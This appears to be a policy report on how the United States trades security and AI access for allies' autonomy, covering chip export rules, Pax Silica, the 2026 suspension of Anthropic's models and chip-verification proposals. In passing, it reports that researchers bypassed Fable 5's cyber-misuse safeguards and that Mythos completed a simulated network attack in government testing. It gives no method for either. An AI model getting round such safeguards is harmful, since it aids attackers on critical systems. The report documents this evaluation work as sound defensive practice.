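A promise not to build nuclear weapons is easier to verify than most promises because a bomb requires rare materials in measurable amounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors count and measure fuel, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with the operator's records. Taiwan's Canadian reactor could produce slightly more than one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so even a modest diversion would have mattered.

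Plutonium is harder to account for in large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. This is one reason Washington has preferred that its clients have no reprocessing plants.

Reactors are also large and expensive, and in the 1970s few countries could supply them. South Korea and Taiwan had to negotiate with foreign companies, whose governments could tell Washington or cancel the sale. Enrichment is easier to hide, as Taiwan's secret programme showed, and small laboratory experiments are easier still. Inspections at declared sites therefore had to be combined with intelligence, including reports from informants such as Chang.

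The United States could readily offer guarantees because it already had a nuclear arsenal, and promising to use it for another ally required little more of it unless war came. A study of all 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000, described by LSE (2014), found that deterrence depended on the alliance pledge and not on stationing the weapons on the ally's territory. But *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that clients who believe a guarantee may also fear being drawn into a nuclear war, and may respond by limiting the alliance or building up their own forces.

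Troops reassured clients better. Inspectors could check whether a client was keeping its promise, but the client had no way to check whether the United States would risk a nuclear war on its behalf. It could count American soldiers, though, and both Adenauer and Park became alarmed when they expected the number to fall. But troops were expensive. In 1963 American forces in West Germany added about $675 million to the US balance-of-payments deficit.

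## Chips, supply chains and demands for exclusivity

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear programmes partly because the United States could withhold reactors, fuel and loans. The United States has similar leverage over AI through chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi may need a licence from Washington even if its chips never pass through the United States. Since 2025 Washington has offered partners access to these chips on various terms.

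### The chip rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, were in the second tier, and India would have needed licences to buy the chips, according to Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026).

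Most second-tier countries would also have had a national cap for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 50,000 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, about eight times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A country at its cap could therefore have trained a large model by the standards of early 2025, but it would have fallen behind as leading developers built bigger data centres. Companies that met American security standards could apply for larger allowances.

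A government could double its cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. This made the exchange of autonomy for chips unusually explicit. Military protection did not guarantee access to chips. The rule put Israel and two NATO members, Poland and Portugal, in the second tier.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so the caps never took effect. It argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with second-tier countries. A 2023 rule still required licences for more than forty countries, including the Gulf states and Kazakhstan, so Washington could still bargain with each of them separately.

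### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had already made one such bargain through G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement with the support of the US and UAE governments. G42 also removed equipment made by China's Huawei. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) cites this as an example of what Washington can obtain by controlling access to chips.

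When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a data centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Under a preliminary deal reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in Abu Dhabi, and to align its national security rules with those of the United States.

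The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its yearly share under the reported deal. It authorised the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both must meet security and reporting conditions, and a company that breaks them can lose its supply.

That month, Saudi Arabia also signed a defence agreement and an AI partnership with the United States during the same visit to Washington, and raised its promised investment there to almost $1 trillion. Of all the dealings since 2025, this visit came closest to offering protection and AI access together. But the two agreements were separate, and neither government has published any term that makes American protection depend on what AI Saudi Arabia develops.

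G42 has since offered Washington closer supervision of its American chips. In February 2026 it proposed using cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits to show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). G42 presented the system as a model for other countries. A client that volunteers for monitoring can reassure its supplier and buy more, but it also gives the supplier better information for enforcing later demands.

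### American AI as a package

In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export American AI in complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The foreign buyer provides a market and pays for the package, but receives no military protection through the programme.

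The buyer gives up autonomy mainly by becoming dependent. A country that buys only chips can run any model on them, while one that buys the whole package relies on American companies for each part and would find it expensive to change suppliers. Bhandari argues that Washington should avoid coercive tactics and assure buyers that it will not arbitrarily withdraw the technology, and expects India to guard against relying too heavily on the United States. India trains its own models, though largely on chips from Nvidia and Google.

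### The Pax Silica Declaration

The State Department's Pax Silica initiative covers far more countries. Its first signatories, in December 2025, were the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that the initiative's architect, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, told a congressional committee that the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do".

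The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) includes the text of the short declaration. The signatories "encourage" joint work on every part of the AI supply chain, from minerals to frontier models. They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, and they "intend" to act together against unfair trade practices. Their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

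The signatories promised only to "endeavour", which means to try. They did not define "trusted partner", set a number of chips, create a body to settle disputes or promise to defend one another.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also reads the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent, but argues that it introduces a loyalty test into the AI trade. It distinguishes "allies", which help build the technology, from "clients", which only buy it, on terms that Washington sets. It expects allies to be supplied first in a shortage. The declaration contains no such ranking, so this is a prediction about how the United States would act.

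Later signings have weakened Elcano's further view that the initiative was for countries with advanced technology of their own, which would explain why India was not a founding member. India joined in February 2026, after the UAE and Qatar. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that ten more signatories followed in June, bringing the total to about two dozen. They included Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, but also Kazakhstan, Panama and El Salvador, which do not make advanced chips.

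The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration shortly after adopting a package of measures on technological sovereignty, including a new law to strengthen its chip supply. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to that sovereignty, so the EU evidently did not think it was giving up an AI industry of its own.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls the arrangement a hub-and-spoke model because the United States combines the shared declaration with separate agreements suited to each partner. This structure resembles that of US alliances in Asia and lets Washington ask for minerals from one country and investment from another. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results after the June summit, and warns that it will weaken if partners see no clear benefit.

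The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### The statements of June and November 2026

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Not all of them belonged to Pax Silica; Bahrain, for example, had not been admitted. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and say they will explore exporting AI together. They also intend to widen access to computing power and to advance both open and closed AI models.

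The statement therefore encourages partners to develop AI and asks them for restraint in regulating it. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules. A government that later passed a strict AI law could expect the US to remind it of its signature, but the statement provides no penalty.

*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States also announced $50 million in assistance and a customs platform called Pax Pass at the summit. The platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and other shipping records, and speed trusted shipments through ports, starting in Panama. Panama would get faster customs and American money, and would share information about its trade, which Bean points out could also help enforce export controls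 on chips and minerals. The State Department invited bids in August, but Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by mid-November.

On 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which moves from general aims towards a common list of things to protect. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the list covers both infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and data systems, and sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how that a hostile state could use for military or economic advantage.

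The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. None of them promised to help another that came under attack, although their declaration that each participant's security is "strengthened by the vigilance of all" sounds like the language of an alliance. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-style obligations.

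The working groups could still lead a partner to give up some control over its trade policy without signing a treaty that requires it. If the governments agree that a material or machine is sensitive, the partner will find it harder to sell that item to China.

### The draft letter on exclusivity

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter that would turn these loose commitments into a choice between the United States and China. According to the report, carried by Gulf Daily News, the draft is addressed to all 35 signatories of the June statement and says that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways". Countries that also joined China's framework would lose their place in the American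 one.

Members of Pax Silica had not agreed to any such condition. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter as an attempt to make up for the framework's lack of binding force. The draft would not fully do so. According to an analysis that bne IntelliNews summarises, it sets no deadline and does not explain which commitments conflict or who would decide.

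The demand resembles strategic denial in the Pacific islands, except that it concerns a rival's AI organisation rather than its warships. It would also limit a partner's ties outside Washington's circle, similar to the lack of independent allies in Lake's security index. But the Pacific islands received a defence guarantee and a large part of their government revenue in return, whereas the letter would have offered continued membership of a group that had so far delivered little.

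The department had not sent the letter by 18 August and could still have changed the wording. It is unclear whether it sent the letter later. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

### Kazakhstan's two memberships

The draft was mainly a response to Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both frameworks. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that the country also signed the agreement establishing China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping launched in Shanghai in July.

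Kazakhstan has long tried to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West at once. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a conference in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, published on 9 November 2026, still described partnerships with both sides. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration that month, but neither did many other members, so its absence is weak evidence of a penalty.

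Suppose Kazakhstan values what it can get through Pax Silica at 5 units and what it can get from China at 3. If it belongs to both groups, it gets 8. If Washington forces a choice, Kazakhstan stays with Pax Silica and loses 3 units. But if Kazakhstan thinks there is only a 50% chance that the American benefits will arrive, it values them at 2.5 units and chooses China. A demand for exclusivity therefore works best after a protector has delivered some benefits, and Pax Silica has yet to deliver most of what it offers.

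Washington has some leverage because data centres replace AI chips every few years, and buyers need permission each time. Kazakhstan was among the countries that needed a licence under the 2023 rule. But Washington wanted Kazakhstan in Pax Silica largely for its critical minerals, and expelling it would make those harder to obtain. Rui Ma, an analyst quoted by bne IntelliNews, argues that the approach could do the United States more harm than good, because partners would come to see American supply chains as a tool of pressure.

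### What China offers

China's main offer is open-weight AI models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026) cites a report that users had downloaded Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Downloads overstate the number of users because one developer may download a model many times, but the gap is very large.

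A government that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model keeps its copy whatever Beijing later decides. Keeping a copy has become more valuable since foreign users lost access to some American models in June 2026. It also means that open weights give China less control over a client than hosted models give the United States, because Beijing could only stop future releases.

China has much less to offer in chips. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of them, and Bhandari notes that these companies concentrate on the domestic market and forgo others such as India. Many countries are therefore likely to want to run Chinese models on American chips, and a demand for exclusivity would make it harder for them to keep doing so.

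Minerals give Beijing a second kind of leverage. According to Elcano, China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 percent. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Like the United States, China can threaten to withhold something its partners would take years to replace.

WAICO's obligations are less clear. Chinese officials and state media present China's approach as open to all. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accuses Washington of building an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. The article criticizes the American terms but reveals little about China's own. But joining WAICO has not forced Kazakhstan out of Pax Silica, and China gains influence over standards and a wider audience for its models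 even if members keep their American ties. China has not offered military protection as part of the arrangement.

### Limits on a partner's own AI

Partners in these arrangements give up autonomy mostly in trade, investment, choice of suppliers and the use of imported chips. None of the published terms prohibits a partner from developing its own AI or limits how capable its models may be.

| Arrangement | What the partner receives | What it gives | Autonomy conceded | Binding? |
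| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 chip rule | Capped access to chips; a higher cap by agreement | Security controls; aligned export rules for the higher cap | Control over how much computing power it can import | Yes, but withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| Gulf deals | Chips, data centres and American partners | Investment; removal of Chinese equipment; security reporting | Choice of suppliers and use of chips | Licence conditions and company contracts are |
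| AI export programme | American technology with financial support | Payment and a market | Freedom to change suppliers cheaply | Only through individual contracts |
| Pax Silica Declaration | A promise to try to provide access; shared investments | Cooperation on supply chains and technology controls | Little so far | No |
| June 2026 statement | Closer cooperation and wider access to compute | Support for light regulation | Some freedom to regulate, in principle | No |
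| San Francisco Declaration | Coordinated protection of supply chains | Work on common security standards | Possibly some control over exports | No |
| Draft exclusivity letter | Continued membership of Pax Silica | A promise to stay out of rival frameworks | Freedom to join China's organisation | Only a draft when Reuters reported it |
| China's offer | Open-weight models and a seat in WAICO | Diplomatic support and wider use of Chinese technology | Little that is visible | WAICO has a founding agreement; its obligations are unclear |

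The chip rule came closest to limiting the size of the models a country could train, since it would have capped the number of chips each country could buy. But the cap covered only imports, and a country could have used its own chips or rented computing power abroad. The Gulf deals also leave most of the new computing power with American companies, so local developers get less than the headline figures. G42 would still receive far more than it could obtain without the deal.

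Elcano expects the United States to go further and discourage any new rival to TSMC or ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, outside its own system. That would restrict a partner's chip industry, though not directly its AI models. No signatory has accepted such a restriction in the published declarations.

In the nuclear bargain, Washington could supply reactors while withholding enrichment and reprocessing. AI chips are harder to restrict in this way because a data centre that answers users' questions can often train a new model as well. Selling chips to a partner therefore usually increases its ability to develop AI. To allow one use and forbid the other, Washington would need to know what the partner was running on the chips. G42's tracking proposal is a step towards this, but a limit on training would also require the two governments to agree on which uses to forbid.

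## Switching off foreign access to AI models

An American company can at any time cut off foreign users from a model that runs in its data centre, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery, whatever the seller's government later decides. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, to stop giving foreigners access to its two most capable models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide and put one back on general sale within three weeks.

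### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced an early version of one of these models, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders who repair them and attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling Mythos openly. The programme covered eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about forty others that run critical infrastructure.

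Cavanaugh and Singer note in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos. In late April the White House opposed a plan to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, officials feared misuse, but they also thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing its service to federal agencies. A protector may therefore put its own agencies ahead of foreign users, even those it trusts.

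In early June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It also offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

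Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required a government licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026). The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

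Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The two sides were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

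The order's legal basis was doubtful. American export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, but people who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers without seeing the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later. But Anthropic had complied within hours of the order, so the legal doubts did not protect foreign users in the meantime.

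Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that letters of this kind do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Washington can therefore cut off an ally's access without formal approval from the State Department, which manages US alliances.

### How access returned

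On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained off for everyone. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the approved list contained more than 100 American companies and agencies, and Chatham House notes that it included no foreign ones. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

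The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly abroad. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners.

### What allies lost and how they responded

The practical loss was fairly small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. The EU had been promised Mythos but had not yet used it. In April Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to British banks within a week, but Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that no European bank had it in mid-June. Losing a model that hospitals or ministries had relied on for a year would do much more harm.

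Allied governments were alarmed by how little influence they had. Britain lobbied the White House for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to every country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Britain received no special treatment despite its close alliance with the United States and AISI's record of testing Anthropic's models. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode showed why the country needed "sovereign AI capability".

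Euronews (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesman said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had to raise the matter with the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant access by itself. After Washington lifted the controls, the spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that he added, "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The US government had often criticised European AI rules, and the remark suggests that the Commission expected someone to link those rules to access.

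The United Arab Emirates responded more mildly. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to take part in designing such controls, so that all would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". When Axios asked how the order would affect his country's search for strategic autonomy, he said it was "too early to tell", according to *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The UAE also needs American licences for its chips, which may explain the tone.

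### The "trusted partners" idea

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June while the models were still switched off. On the sidelines, delegates and Lutnick discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. These partners could have been countries or companies, and they would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

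President Emmanuel Macron of France said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). But in their joint statement the G7 leaders only asked officials to study AI's effects on finance, productivity and jobs. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" to mean the approved American organisations. The G7 governments had not announced a scheme by the time he lifted the controls altogether four days later, which removed the immediate need for one.

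So allies gained no agreed right to be consulted or exempted next time. A scheme could have given them one, but it would also have let Washington add partners to a list or remove them. Under the terms of 26 June, Lutnick could already do the same with American organisations.

### How revocable each form of access is

A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can cut off or restore a user's access from one minute to the next. The user keeps any answers it has already received, including code and repairs to its systems.

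A country can stockpile reactor fuel in case it loses its supplier, but if it relies on a foreign AI model, it cannot stockpile answers to questions it has not yet thought of. The nearest equivalent is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. This copies only part of the original model's ability and takes a lot of computing power, and developers try to prevent it. Fable 5 slowed down automatically when it detected such attempts, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

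| Form of access | What a client keeps after a cut-off | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model hosted in the United States | Past answers | All further use, within hours |
| The same model hosted by an American company on the client's territory | Past answers and the building | All further use, within hours |
| Chips already delivered | Working chips, for several years | Replacements and additions |
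| Model weights held locally | A working model, for as long as it has chips to run it | Later versions |

The second row matters because several governments want American companies to build data centres on their soil. The French council argues that such centres might help France in negotiations but could not stop Washington from having an American service switched off. Whoever controls the running model can cut off access, wherever the machines are. By contrast, chips that have already been delivered lose their value gradually, as better ones appear elsewhere, so a client cut off from new chips has years to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

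Hosted access to AI models is unusually convenient for a protector to withhold. Removing a division from South Korea took months and weakened the peninsula's defence, whereas a protector can end access to a model in an afternoon and restore it nearly as quickly. A threat to end access is more believable because the protector loses little by carrying it out and can easily reverse it.

The June order, however, cut off everyone's access to the models because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. To pressure one ally, Washington would need companies to be able to identify that country's users. This is fairly easy for large organisations with their own contracts, as the list of 26 June showed, but much harder for millions of individual accounts.

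### The cost of switching off

Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that Anthropic lost its newest product just after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, when investors valued the company at more than $900 billion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to relent, including some who worked to protect the networks that the order was meant to keep safe.

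The United States also put its reputation as a supplier at risk. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. Suppose a European bank values a year's use of an American model at 10 units, and a weaker model on its own machines at 8. A sudden cut-off would mean a loss of 40 units. The American model is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is below 5 percent a year. A bank that put the chance at 1 percent before June and 10 percent afterwards would switch, even if nobody had threatened its country.

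Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected the order to move much of the world a little further towards Chinese open-weight models. Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could reduce confidence in the whole American industry. These early judgements, made within weeks of the order, do not show how many customers left. They do suggest that longer and more frequent cut-offs do more harm to reputation, so a protector can use this power occasionally but would weaken it by using it often.

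### Whether Washington wanted anything from its allies

The episode showed that the United States can deny its allies a leading model within hours. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would do so to obtain a concession from them. Lutnick did not ask any foreign government for anything in his reported letters. If the aim had been to pressure allies, he could have exempted the cooperative ones, but Britain asked for an exemption and did not get it. City AM reports that the original intention was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them. That would explain why Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence services in a few hostile countries and then applied it to every foreigner.

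In effect, Washington used foreign customers' access as leverage over an American company, and Anthropic made the concessions. It strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

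One report suggests that allies' own conduct also mattered. According to Semafor, American officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. This concern resembles the condition that G42 remove its Chinese equipment. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while its access was suspended, but there is no evidence that either side connected the two.

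The US government also kept the power it had used. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools" to limit the spread of their models. Allied governments know this too, and a later administration could issue the demand that this one did not make.

### Access in late 2026

Anthropic's leading public model is on general sale again, and its successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*, is available directly from Anthropic and through the large American cloud companies. Mythos is still restricted, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to vetted partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test the model first, although similar American bodies had been able to. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. It may have been an exception, since AISI had tested OpenAI's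 GPT-6 Astra before that model's release only a week earlier.

The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Mythos 5.1 was out, but the agency could not use it. No published American order required either delay. A company can delay an ally's access without being told to by its government, so the ally has to satisfy both the company and that government.

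Some models may never reach outside customers. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trained experimental versions of this kind. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. If companies kept their strongest models for internal use, allies who were promised access to the models on sale would still be well behind the American laboratories, even if Washington never cut off that access.

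## Proposals to trade AI access for limits on AI development

None of the terms the United States has published since 2025 stops a partner from building its own AI. Several researchers have proposed bargains that would restrict how a partner builds it, and a few have proposed stricter limits. Most of these proposals are modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which a state accepts rules and inspections in return for technology.

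### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its rules. Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, took the name from Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered disease. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models away from states outside the club.

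A member could still develop frontier AI, but not under lax rules, and it could no longer sell outsiders the means to develop it. In return it could choose from several benefits, including subsidised access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed benefit could wreck the bargain, because a state that received chips or model weights could leave the club and keep them.

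An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software. A state that never joined would face the same restrictions.

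O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether inspectors can verify, at an acceptable cost, how a country uses its chips. The scheme also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. Any government in the club, including the leader's, may regulate its own AI project leniently if it sees the project as vital to national security.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

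Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a simpler exchange. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check whether countries met them. The states that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that had passed. The NPT has a similar rule for nuclear material. Belfield's agreement is more open than what Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a "strategy of control", which keeps cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies. Any country could qualify for chips by complying, and a country that lost access could regain it.

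Enforcement would begin with a registry tracking each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Auditors would then visit data centres at random to check that the chips were there. Future chips could help to verify their location by responding to a coded message from a nearby server. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away.

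Belfield also considers *remote enforcement*, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate from another party. A delivered chip would then be almost as easy to switch off as a model hosted in the United States.

The agreement would need the active support of only a few governments, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A country that refused to join could keep the chips it had, but those chips would fall behind newer ones within a few years.

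### An allied project led by Washington

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier models. Allies would contribute money, energy, researchers and their parts of the chip supply chain. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could object or withdraw but would have no vote. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that paid more received more technology and earlier access.

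Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or approved bodies in each country could hold a copy of its weights. Inspectors would monitor those bodies to stop them from copying the weights or retraining the model for dangerous purposes. If the project went well, chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the project. Companies and allies outside it would then lack the chips to train a frontier model, even without a ban.

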